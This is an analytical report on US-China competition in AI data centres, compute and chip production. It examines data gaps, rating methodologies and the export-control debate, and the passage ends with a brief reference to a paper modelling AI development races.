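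Everlyn and colleagues reply that it is lazy to describe China's data centres as empty. They accept that vacancy is high and that landlords undercut one another, but argue that new AI data centres are filling very quickly. Their best evidence is the 1.3 gigawatts of first-half orders at GDS and VNET, which readers can check in the companies' filings. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu also more than doubled their combined capital spending in a year, and all three spent more cash than they took in.

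The two sides are mostly describing different data centres. The critics' figures cover government-sponsored centres in the west in 2024 and early 2025, while SemiAnalysis's cover halls that internet companies ordered in 2026. SemiAnalysis is more convincing about the present market, but orders don't show how many chips are running, and its claim of "remarkable speed" is hard to reconcile with halls that take a year to fill. Its figures also don't show that the older western centres have come into use.

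Electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent, which began in November 2025 for data centres with Chinese chips, are weak evidence of poor demand, although The Strategist treats them as a sign of it. Chinese chips use more power than Nvidia's best chips for the same work, and customers could no longer buy Nvidia's. The subsidies would make sense as compensation for the extra power use even if every data centre were full.

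### Construction speed and cost

Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies routinely finish 100-megawatt data centres in under 12 months. Builders face few protests or shortages of power or labour, and they assemble sites from factory-made modules, as Tencent was already doing in 2014. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes two to three years as fast for data centres in general.

Data centres take time to come into full use after they are built. Huawei's first building at Horinger, which is well under 100 megawatts, showed signs of operation only about 20 months after the project's launch ceremony. If a landlord takes 12 months to build a hall and tenants take another 12 to fill it, the hall reaches full use two years after construction begins.

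Construction is also cheap. Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 cost guide puts a typical data centre in mainland China at $7.1 million per megawatt, compared with $16 million in Japan and $14.4 million in Singapore, according to TechNode Global. Taiwan is slightly cheaper, at $6.5 million. Builders also provide some of the financing. Sean reports that GDS will build about 12 billion yuan worth of data centres in 2026 but pay only 8.5 billion that year, so suppliers will have to wait for the rest. The building is a small part of the cost of an AI site, though. Epoch AI's standard rate for a complete site is $38 million per megawatt, more than five times the cost of the Chinese building.

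### Why power is not the binding constraint

*China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States. China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030. Rystad expects 28 gigawatts of new data centres over the same period, less than 2 per cent of the planned generating capacity. Two thirds of the planned capacity is renewable, and wind and solar plants produce well below their rated power on average, but the additions would still supply far more power than the new data centres need.

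Forecasts of how much electricity the data centres will need vary widely. Rystad expects 289 terawatt-hours in 2030. Eco-Business' *Is China's energy system ready for the AI boom?* reports that the IEA expects a 170 per cent rise from 2024, which would bring the total to about 280. Wood Mackenzie expects 774, or an average draw of 88 gigawatts. That average is higher than the total capacity that either Rystad or the IEA foresees. Even Wood Mackenzie's forecast would be only 6 per cent of China's electricity consumption.

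The United States has more trouble delivering power to new sites. Yew and Wen cite the IEA's estimate that a transmission line in a rich country takes four to eight years to build, and OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China. But DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the American lead in capacity will remain substantial through 2030. The 118 gigawatts would be almost twice Rystad's figure for China.

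Power can still be scarce in some places. Blackridge lists shortages in China's largest cities as a constraint, and the supply of renewable electricity that the hubs require doesn't always match hourly demand. Price differences matter less. The Strategist puts solar power at as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west and up to 0.43 in parts of the east. For a site drawing a steady 100 megawatts, that gap is worth about 210 million yuan, or $31 million, a year. Such a site, with 80 megawatts of IT power, would cost about $3 billion to build at Epoch AI's rate, so the annual saving is 1 per cent of that.

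China has enough power for many more advanced chips than it has. Its official total for AI computing power, 2,592 EFLOPS in September 2026, would need only about 4.4 gigawatts of IT power if it all came from Ascend 910Cs. Weaker chips would need more, but Rystad attributes nearly 16 gigawatts of China's capacity at the end of 2026 to AI and high-performance computing. If the 1.5 million chips Huawei expects to make in 2026 each drew as much power as a 910C, they would need 1.9 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the capacity Rystad expects China to add that year.

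## How could China's competitiveness in data centres be rated?

China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, but it has only about two fifths as much finished data centre capacity and a seventh as much AI compute. A rating can make China look strong or weak depending on which of these it counts. A usable definition of competitiveness is therefore how well China's data centres can do a particular job, compared with America's, at a particular time. The jobs that come up most often are training the largest models, serving many users, building quickly and cheaply, selling computing abroad, and continuing to operate when foreign supplies stop.

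### Competitive at what?

Training the largest models takes thousands of good chips working together on one site. CAICT says that training a large general-purpose model requires a high-end cluster of 10,000 accelerators with performance in the EFLOPS range. It considers centres with around a tenth of that performance sufficient to run finished models or to train models with up to about ten billion parameters. The ministry's count of 52 sites with more than 10,000 accelerators suggests that China has many sites that might qualify for training large models, though some of those chips are probably slow or poorly connected. China does much worse in a comparison with the best American site, since Huawei's Horinger campus has about 7 per cent of the AI compute of Colossus 2.

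China compares better with the US at serving users than at raw arithmetic, because its chips have high memory bandwidth relative to their arithmetic speed. The 1.5 million H20s in ChinaTalk's count equal only 224,000 H100s by arithmetic, but 1.8 million by memory bandwidth. With Huawei's chips, older Nvidia models and smuggled chips included, the stock inside China equals roughly 3.3 million H100s by bandwidth, compared with 1.8 million by arithmetic. Because Nvidia's newer chips have about the same balance of bandwidth and arithmetic as the H100, a China-to-US ratio of 0.14 by arithmetic would be about 0.25 by bandwidth. The right ratio for serving users probably lies between the two, since processing large batches of requests also takes arithmetic.

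China is most competitive in construction speed. Its companies finish 100-megawatt sites in under a year, and the server maker Inspur says it assembled a computing centre in Jinan from 119 prefabricated containers in 120 days, according to the news site Huanqiu, though Inspur was describing its own product. The United States is still expected to add more capacity. Rystad expects China to add 28 gigawatts in the five years to 2030, while DIGITIMES's forecast for the United States implies more than 60 gigawatts in four years.

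China sells little computing abroad. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of global cloud computing exports. Even if China supplied the other 13 per cent, it would export only 15 per cent as much as the United States. Trade figures can miss sales that a company makes from a data centre in the customer's own country, but this applies to American companies too.

How well China would withstand a cut in supply depends on what is cut. If foreign chips and parts stopped arriving, the installed chips would keep running, and growth would depend on what Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals could make. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and would be nearer 1 per cent with only Chinese memory. If foreign cloud companies also ended their contracts, Chinese companies would lose more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total.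 A disaster in Taiwan would also stall American growth, because Nvidia's chips come from there, and China's relative position might improve.

### What existing ratings measure

The standard guide to rating countries is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and the European Commission's research centre. The handbook warns that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured", and lists competitiveness among the subjects where ratings "might be very subjective". Of the ten steps it recommends, the most important for data centres are to define the subject, choose indicators that match it, deal openly with missing data, convert the indicators to a common scale, justify the weights and test how far the result depends on these choices.

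Three ratings come up regularly in discussions of China's computing power. CAICT publishes an index of provinces. IDC, Inspur and Tsinghua University compile the Global Computing Index, whose 2022–23 edition is IDC's *2022-2023全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023). *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford University's ranking of countries by AI activity.

| Rating | Who is ranked | Contents | Weights | Treatment of thin or missing data |
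|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT, data for 2023 | Chinese provinces | 14 indicators in 5 groups | Experts compare indicators in pairs | Dropped its data centre indicator; omits Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan |
| IDC, data for 2022 | 15 countries | 20 scores in 4 groups | About half for computing power, judging by the scores | Gives every country all 20 scores |
| Fattorini and colleagues, data for 2023 | 36 countries | 42 indicators in 8 groups | Expert panel; users can change them | Lower weight for a group with few indicators |

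None of the three rates AI data centres directly. IDC comes closest, scoring the United States ahead of China by 85 to 74 on the number of data centres, 85 to 65 on their average PUE, and 82 to 41 on spending on their software and services. But counting sites gives a telecom room the same weight as a gigawatt campus. Stanford's ranking has a group of indicators for infrastructure, alongside others for areas such as research, education and public opinion. The China Communications Industry Association's data centre committee (2025) compares computing competitiveness across world regions, but looks at policy, technology, industry, applications, talent and energy together.

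Some of the indicators are poor proxies. CAICT measures chip-making by the number of integrated circuits a province produces, so a cheap controller counts as much as an AI accelerator. Gansu, a poor western province, is third on its list of leading producers, ahead of Shanghai. Another indicator counts the local projects that CAICT's parent ministry has picked as model cases. CAICT assigns computing equipment to provinces by the distribution of the market, which may mean the buyer's address. That would explain why neither Guizhou nor Inner Mongolia is among the leading provinces it names in the newer edition, although both are high on another CAICT list of computing capacity.

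IDC measures AI compute by a year's spending on AI servers. On that measure, the United States scored 84 points and China 82 in 2022. A year earlier, China had spent more than the United States, according to IDC's *2021-2022全球计算力指数评估报告* (2023). These figures show how much Chinese companies were willing to pay, but they are a weaker guide to the performance those companies got, especially after American export controls began in October 2022. One year's spending also leaves out the chips a country already has.

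Converting the figures to points makes the gaps look smaller. In 2022 the American server market was worth $53 billion, almost twice the Chinese market's $27 billion. The IDC scores for general computing, which also take account of servers' share of spending, were 91 for America and 70 for China. The total scores were 82 and 71, but this does not mean that China had 87 per cent of America's computing power.

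Comparing editions is risky too. Sun (2021), in *China, US computing power gap shrinks*, reports that an early edition gave the United States 75 points and China 66. The next edition gave China 70 and described this as a rise of 13.5 per cent, which implies a starting score of about 62, not 66, so the scoring had evidently changed. The list of countries also changed for 2022, adding Singapore and Ireland and dropping Russia and Malaysia.

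The OECD calls all weights "essentially value judgements", and existing ratings set them in several ways. CAICT uses the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare indicators in pairs, judging how much more important one is than the other, and a calculation turns their answers into percentages. Huawei's *GDII Methodology*, for the company's index of countries' digital development, uses factor analysis, which gives more weight to groups of indicators that move together with the rest. It assigns 15 per cent to data processing and storage and 10 per cent to energy. Such weights are based on correlations, which, the OECD points out, may not reflect an indicator's real influence. Stanford lets users set their own weights, as does Harvard's Belfer Center (2025) in its ranking of 25 countries' strength in AI, chips and three other technologies.

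CAICT and IDC also compare their scores with economic output, a check the OECD recommends. CAICT finds that each extra point is associated with about 122 billion yuan more provincial output, and IDC finds that each point adds 0.17 per cent to a country's output. Both treat computing power as a cause of growth, and Inspur, which helped produce the IDC index, has a commercial interest in that interpretation because it sells servers. But richer places can afford more servers, which would produce the same pattern.

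The newest scores in Stanford's ranking are 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for third-placed India, according to AIgazine's *US Tops 2025 AI Rankings with 78.60 Score as 36 Countries Compete*. They use data up to 2024, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the ranking will be updated by the end of 2026. China scores 47 per cent of the American total in this rating and 87 per cent in another, while chip counts put its AI compute at 14 per cent of America's. These figures cover different dates and measure different things, but China is second in each case, so its rank alone does not show the differences.

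### A scorecard

A more useful rating would rate each job separately, with an indicator, a ratio, a range and a date. The ratios below divide China's figure by America's, so a ratio above 1 means China is ahead. The grades describe the strength of the evidence. A means good statistics exist for both countries, B means the figure depends on at least one large assumption, and C means it comes from a single estimate that gives only an upper or lower limit.

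| Job | Indicator | China ÷ US | Range | Date | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models | AI compute at Horinger and Colossus 2 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.12 | Late 2026 | B |
| Serving many users | AI compute in each country | 0.14 | 0.10–0.40 | October 2026 | B |
| Building fast and cheaply | Finished data centre capacity | 0.43 | 0.43–0.71 | Late 2026 | B |
| Building fast and cheaply | Electricity generated | 2.4 | narrow | 2025 | A |
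| Selling abroad | Cloud computing exports | not known | 0–0.15 | About 2025 | C |
| Withstanding a cut in supply | AI chip output of Huawei and Nvidia | 0.04 | 0.01–0.06 | 2026 (forecast) | B |

The 0.14 for AI compute comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 10 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022 went to China and 72 per cent to the United States. The range comes from Pilz and colleagues' older data. One end assumes that they found twice as large a share of China's systems as of America's, and the other end assumes the reverse. Other estimates fall within this range. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites shares of 15 per cent for China and 70 per cent for the United States, a ratio of 0.21. It also cites RAND, an American research organisation, which puts the American lead in high-performance clusters at up to ten to one.

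The central figure for finished capacity divides SemiAnalysis's 24 gigawatts for China by its 56 for the United States. The top of the range uses Rystad's forecast of 40 gigawatts for China instead, and is too high if that forecast counts total facility power. Finished capacity is an imperfect measure of building because it reflects years of past demand. Construction time and cost would be better measures, but the IEA's estimate of two to three years is worldwide and Cushman & Wakefield's cost guide covers Asia-Pacific, so neither gives a ratio of China to the United States.

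Whether to adjust for population depends on what the rating is for. The OECD recommends dividing indicators by population or another measure of size when comparing large and small countries. China has about four times as many people as America, and its AI compute per person is only about 3 per cent of the American level. That figure is relevant to how much AI each resident could use, although American data centres serve customers all over the world. It doesn't matter for training, because a given model takes the same amount of compute to train whatever the population of its developer's country.

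### Four ratios, three verdicts

Suppose someone wanted a single score anyway. As an illustration only, take four of the ratios: 0.14 for AI compute, 0.07 for the flagship site, 0.43 for gigawatts and 1.0 for electricity. Electricity is capped at 1.0 on the assumption that having more power than the chips can use brings no further advantage. Three common rules give three very different answers:

arithmetic mean = (0.14 + 0.07 + 0.43 + 1.0) ÷ 4 = 0.41

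geometric mean = fourth root of (0.14 × 0.07 × 0.43 × 1.0) = 0.25

weakest link = the smallest of the four = 0.07

An arithmetic mean lets any strength make up for any weakness at a constant rate. A gain of 0.1 in the score for gigawatts would exactly cancel a loss of 0.1 in the score for AI compute. But a country can't train a model without chips, however much electricity it has. A constant rate might be reasonable if the country were choosing between two sources of electricity.

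With a geometric mean, equal percentage changes in any input have the same effect on the score. Doubling the flagship ratio from 0.07 to 0.14 raises the score by 19 per cent, as would doubling the gigawatts. Strengths can still compensate for weaknesses, but less easily when a ratio is very low. This suits inputs that work together, such as chips and the power to run them, but a single zero makes the whole score zero.

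The weakest-link rule sets the rating by the lowest score, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. This is nearly right for training one enormous model on one site, but far too harsh for serving users, because operators can spread that work over many smaller sites. The rule also makes the entire rating depend on one campus. If Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's site at Ulanqab is right, the largest known Chinese site scores 0.11 instead of 0.07.

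The table shows whether China's rating stays below half the American level when the inputs change.

| Change | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| AI compute at 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| AI compute at 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| AI compute, flagship and gigawatts all at the top of their ranges | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Electricity at 2.4, without the cap | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
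| AI compute and flagship only | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Varying AI compute over its whole range, a factor of four, doesn't change the verdict under any rule. The arithmetic mean passes one half only if AI compute and gigawatts are both well above their central estimates, and the other two rules still put China below one half in that case. Removing the cap on electricity nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, a much larger effect than any uncertainty about chips, even though the data on China are unchanged. It raises the geometric mean only to 0.32, slightly less than with AI compute at 0.40, and the weakest-link score doesn't change.

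The last row uses only the two measures of compute, and the three rules almost agree there, at between 0.07 and 0.11. Most of the disagreement in the original example therefore came from including gigawatts and electricity, which are inputs that help to produce AI compute. The OECD advises against mixing inputs and outputs when the aim is to measure performance. The two compute measures still overlap somewhat, because the national total includes the chips at Horinger.

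The choice of equal weights also has a large effect. A panel interested in frontier AI might reasonably give AI compute and the flagship site 40 per cent each, and the other two 10 per cent each. The same four ratios would then have a weighted arithmetic mean of 0.23.

The OECD also describes methods that ignore the size of the gaps and count only who is ahead on each indicator. The United States would win this example by three to one, whichever values within the ranges were used. Such a count reliably shows who leads, but not by how much.

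### Impute, score as zero, or show a range?

Any rating of China has to deal with missing data. The OECD distinguishes data missing by pure chance, data missing for reasons that depend on something else that is known, and data missing because of their own values, as when rich households are less likely to report their income. Many of China's gaps seem to be of the third kind, because owners have most reason to hide their largest clusters and their smuggled chips. The usual statistical methods for filling gaps, known as imputation, assume that data aren't missing because of their own values.

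The flagship ratio shows how much the choice of how to fill in a missing value matters. Before Epoch AI measured Horinger and similar sites, an analyst would have had no figure for this ratio. Using the average of the other three ratios would have given 0.52, seven times the present estimate. A more thoughtful assumption, that China's chips were as concentrated in one site as America's, would have given 0.14, still twice the present estimate. Scoring the missing ratio as zero would have left the arithmetic mean at 0.39, close to the present result, but reduced the geometric mean and the weakest link to zero.

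Scoring a blank as zero implies that China has no large site, when in fact nobody outside the country has measured one. It also perversely rewards openness, since a country could improve its score just by publishing data. This scoring makes sense only if the rating is meant to measure transparency.

Leaving the indicator out is the most common solution, but it can also skew the rating. CAICT removed the computing capacity of data centres from its provincial index, citing the availability and representativeness of the data. The index now covers less of what its readers are likely to look for, even though CAICT belongs to the ministry that collects the national total. Stanford takes a milder approach, giving less weight to its thinly documented group on responsible AI. The OECD warns that weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure. For China, that would mean more weight for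 electricity, where the country leads, and less for chips.

A range is better here than a single value. The OECD prefers imputation that produces several plausible values for each blank, so that the final score reflects the uncertainty. For the flagship site, an analyst without satellite images could have tried values from 0.03 to 0.14 and calculated a score for each. The geometric mean would have ranged from 0.21 to 0.30, which includes today's 0.25, but only because the analyst had guessed the range well. No formula would reveal a much larger hidden site, so the range should come with a plain statement of its assumptions.

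### Is one number worth having?

Supporters of single scores argue that such scores attract attention, are easy to follow over time and let people compare complicated subjects at a glance. The OECD agrees, but warns that they also encourage simple conclusions and can hide serious weaknesses. A score of 0.41 for China would get more headlines than a six-row table, but it would hide the fact that China is far ahead in electricity and far behind in chips.

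For a narrow question, one number can work well. An official who wants to know whether export controls are holding back the training of large models needs the ratio between the largest sites, and perhaps the ratio of chip output. A cloud company deciding where to build cares about cost, time and power. Neither would learn much from an average of all these measures, and each would be misled by the other's figures.

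A combined score is harder to defend, because there is no agreed way to weigh a gigawatt against a chip. Anyone who publishes one should at least show the scorecard beside it and let readers change the weights, as Stanford does, and should give the score as a range. In the illustration, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.39 to 0.56 and the geometric mean from 0.19 to 0.43 when AI compute, the flagship site and gigawatts move together from the bottom to the top of their ranges. These figures leave out China's ability to sell abroad and to withstand a cut in supply, where its ratios are low and the evidence is partly guesswork.

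## How do gaps in the data shape judgements about AI competition?

In the scorecard, China's AI compute is somewhere between a tenth and two fifths of the American level. People who use such figures in an argument rarely quote the range. They take one number, leave out what it covers and add an interpretation, which can make China look weaker or stronger than the evidence supports.

### From a database to a bank's chart

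The most familiar comparison gives the United States about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 per cent. These figures come from Pilz and colleagues and cover only the AI supercomputers they had found by March 2025, which made up a tenth to a fifth of the world total by performance. They believed that the distribution was still "broadly representative". But Epoch AI's documentation for the same data describes coverage of Chinese companies as "particularly poor". It estimates that the database includes about 2 per cent of the chips Nvidia designed for China, compared with 20 to 37 per cent of its H100s.

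The data reached the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, in 2025, when Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, gave the United States 74 per cent of "global high-end AI compute" and China 14 per cent. The coverage figure appears only in a note under the chart. Haag calls indicators of China's high-end compute "unreliable" in an appendix and warns that smuggling may lead to underestimates, but says in the introduction only that China's position in infrastructure is "less clear". De Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, warned more plainly, though also in a chart note, that readers should treat the Chinese figures as "lower-bound estimates".

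The Japanese bank MUFG used the comparison in the same month in *The AI Weekly* (2026), which says the United States "currently controls about 75% of global frontier AI compute". Its chart cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve but leaves out both the coverage and the lower bound. Payden &amp; Rygel, an American investment firm, had published similar shares before Haag in *Share of global AI compute by country* (2025).

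| Source | Date | US | China | What the shares supposedly measure | Where the coverage warning is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | April 2025 | 75% | 15% | AI supercomputers in the dataset | With the chart |
| Payden &amp; Rygel | September 2025 | 72% | 16% | "Global AI compute capacity" | None beside the figures |
| Haag | October 2025 | 74% | 14% | "Global high-end AI compute" | Chart note and appendix |
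| de Soyres and colleagues | February 2026 | 69% | 18% | AI-related computing capacity | Chart note |
| MUFG | February 2026 | 75% | 15% | "Global frontier AI compute" | None beside the chart |

The shares for de Soyres and colleagues are calculated from the data behind their chart in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. The data show 359 EFLOPS of 16-bit capacity in China in July 2025, out of 2,042 worldwide.

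Losing the warning made a rough figure look like a measurement, though it didn't produce a false ranking, since chip counts also put the United States far ahead. The phrase "lower bound" can also mislead, because it applies to the amount of compute China has and not to its share of the world total. That share isn't necessarily higher than the chart suggests, because the database also misses most American compute. If 2,042 EFLOPS was 10 to 20 per cent of what existed, the world had between 10,200 and 20,400 EFLOPS. China's official total for June 2025 was 788 EFLOPS, or 4 to 8 per cent of that. Even if officials had missed half of China's chips, its share would have been 8 to 15 per cent, still below the chart's 18 per cent.

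The database also changed. Haag's 14 per cent and the later 18 per cent both refer to July 2025, but Federal Reserve staff downloaded the data in August for the first note and in December for the second. Between the two downloads, China's ratio to the United States rose from 0.19 to 0.26. The figure for China at the end of 2024 changed more, from 146 EFLOPS in Pilz and colleagues to 349 in the later data. Epoch AI may have found more systems, or the Federal Reserve's staff may have included less certain ones, but neither would mean that China had built more capacity by those dates.

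The Chinese series has no values between December 2024 and July 2025. It rises by 3 per cent across that gap, while the American total rises by 52 per cent. Some of this difference may be real, because the official Chinese series also grew slowly in the first half of 2025, but six months without data do not show that growth stopped.

### Other partial counts

One of Haag's appendix tables has a more serious undercount. It lists 504 megawatts of planned data centre investment for China from 2024 to 2026, compared with 5,796 for the United States. Rystad expects China to add about 8,000 megawatts in 2026 alone, and two companies, GDS and VNET, won orders for 1,300 megawatts in six months. The American figure is probably too low as well, but anyone who relied on the eleven-to-one ratio would have missed most of China's data centre construction.

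Haag counts 379 data centres in China, using a commercial directory, and notes that such counts vary greatly. Hanso cites a Chinese figure of 633 for large and very large sites alone in 2023.

A list of measured sites can be mistaken for a world ranking. Liang's headline in August 2026 was that China "places three in global top 60". The 60 were the sites in Epoch AI's database, which then covered about 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, so they were not necessarily the world's 60 largest. Epoch AI had searched China's main hubs for very large campuses, so a low Chinese count at the very top is credible. The count is much less informative about places 20 to 60, where an unmeasured Chinese site could easily belong.

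Mixing a partial count with a complete one causes a different error. Tao puts China's official total of 788 EFLOPS next to Epoch AI's shares of 70 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. The official total aims to cover every AI chip in China, but the 15 per cent share is based only on the systems that Pilz and colleagues found. Dividing 788 EFLOPS by 15 per cent gives a world total of about 5,250 EFLOPS, or 5.3 million H100s. Five months later, Epoch AI estimated the world stock at 20 million H100 equivalents.

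### Plans that look like capacity

Counting announced projects pushes estimates up. More than half the capacity that Strider and SCSP counted was at sites that had not been built. Their introduction groups together data centres that China had "built or announced" and presents the programme as a state-directed campaign to dominate global AI. Announcements are reasonable evidence of what officials want, but weak evidence that a campaign is succeeding.

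The same caution applies to American and Gulf plans. The second chart by de Soyres and colleagues adds up planned AI clusters worldwide. American capacity would rise from about 1,400 EFLOPS in July 2025 to 40,900 in 2030, and capacity outside the United States, the European Union and China would rise 164-fold, from 197 to 32,300. According to a footnote, these plans should not be treated as a forecast.

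The chart leaves China out because too little is known about its projects. This is more honest than inventing a figure, but a reader who skips the note may think China is not competing. China has since published a 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS, which would give it 11 per cent of the total if the target is measured at 16-bit precision. This comparison is unfair to China in one respect, because the other countries' figures include projects that companies may never build, while China's growth since 2025 has been fast enough to reach its target.

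### One refusal, two explanations

When evidence about motives is missing, people tend to assume the motive that suits their argument. In 2025 Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which McGuire wrote that December for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. McGuire considered only one other explanation, that Beijing didn't understand how few chips China could make. The same month, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was reluctant to buy American chips because it wanted semiconductor independence.

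These explanations support different policies. Withholding the chips hurts China if Beijing badly wants them, but if it wants its own industry to grow, selling them might slow that growth. Later events fit Sacks's explanation somewhat better, because Washington approved sales of the much stronger H200 in January 2026 and Beijing still restricted its import. But Beijing could have been holding out for an even stronger chip, or it could want foreign chips now and independence later. Customs and sales data can't settle Beijing's motives because they only show what China bought.

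### China is far behind, so the controls work

McGuire makes the best-documented case that China is far behind. By total processing performance, the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' own plans implied they would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output conflicted. The US Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought a memory shortage would limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000, even though it might have enough processor silicon for far more.

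McGuire dealt with this by calculating two cases. The central case assumed 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026. The other, which McGuire called very aggressive, doubled both numbers. Even in the second case, Huawei would produce only about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

The very aggressive figure for 2025 now looks about right. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 Ascend chips, four times the Commerce Department's number. For 2026, it expects 1.5 million, halfway between McGuire's two cases. The conclusion still holds, because Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case for 2028 and found that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China produced, its output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

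A fourfold disagreement over the number of chips therefore doesn't change the judgement of whether Huawei is close to matching Nvidia. It matters more for judging how quickly China's own stock of chips is growing and whether American officials can predict Huawei's production.

This camp has interests too. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls. Officials in the present administration also like to stress the American lead. IANS's *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (2026) reports that forecast from the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The forecast is plausible, since the United States received 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. But its cumulative share since 2022 was 72 per cent, which can rise to 80 only if the country receives more than 80 per cent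 of new compute for a while.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, objects to judging AI competition by chips, leading models and cloud services, where it argues America is strongest. It argues that a broader comparison would include energy, raw materials, mobile networks and the devices on which people use AI. This criticism does not make the chip estimates wrong, but it does mean that better data on data centres would still leave part of the competition unmeasured.

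### China is catching up, so the controls fail

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of this view. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. He argues that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and gave Huawei the money to improve. A Huawei executive went further in August 2025, claiming that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

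Both companies have a lot at stake. Huawei wants customers to trust its chips, and Geopolitechs also reports that Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025. They may still be right, but market share is poor evidence of China's total compute. Nvidia's share could halve because Huawei had made many more chips or because Nvidia could sell fewer, and China's total compute would be very different in the two cases.

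Comparisons of whole systems provide better evidence. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that Huawei doesn't need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can connect enough weaker chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, which are together rated at 289,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200s is rated at 162,000 trillion. Huawei's system is about 1.8 times as fast on paper, but it needs more than five times as many chips, and Huawei is short of chips. McGuire calculates that even with very high production, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 comparable racks.

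Chinese developers have also reported large training runs on domestic hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, one of several claims that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks against public evidence. The size of the cluster is believable, because if the accelerators were 910Cs, they would come to about 38,500 H100e, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus. Such a run would be a real success and would show that China can train large models without Nvidia, though not on the scale of Colossus 2, which has nearly 30 times the cluster's compute.

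Smuggling gives this camp another argument, but the gap in the data makes its strength hard to judge. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for smuggled compute is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, compared with about 1.2 million from legal imports and Chinese production. Smuggled chips therefore make up about a fifth of the compute in China at the low end, where the controls look fairly tight, and more than half at the high end. Advocates on either side can accurately quote the end that supports their case.

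### What Chinese executives say

Chinese AI developers mostly describe a shortage of compute. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that technology leaders were playing down expectations of overtaking the United States. At a conference in Beijing that January, Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. DeepSeek mentioned its lack of compute in a technical paper a month earlier.

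In a paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith estimates that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI compute as the United States in 2026. Feith, a former official in both Trump administrations, supports the estimate with executives' statements that their companies are short of chips. Such statements are fairly strong evidence, because admitting a shortage rarely wins a company customers. But it can help executives to win subsidies, persuade Beijing to allow more imports or excuse a disappointing model.

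A company also has a shortage whenever it has fewer chips than it wants, however many it has. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, and nobody takes this as a sign that America has little compute. The Chinese complaints show that more chips would be useful in China, but not how many China already has.

### Does the size of the gap settle the argument?

On present evidence, the first camp is right that China is far behind in AI compute and in chip production. Whether the controls caused this depends on what China would have had without them. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026. These would have added three million H100e, compared with the about 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counted in the country in April. An addition of that size would be important even after allowing for any plausible error in the estimates.

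Huang's claim is about the longer term. The controls could keep China short of compute in 2026 and also leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2035 than it would have had without them. Counting today's chips can't test that, so the two sides could still disagree about the policy even if they agreed on all the numbers.

American officials may have better figures than the public does, but nobody outside government can tell. ChinaTalk argues that Washington can't know how China uses its compute without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that the government secretly has a credible estimate.

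### Does knowing more make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. It challenges the intuition that rivals would behave more sensibly if they knew each other's strength.

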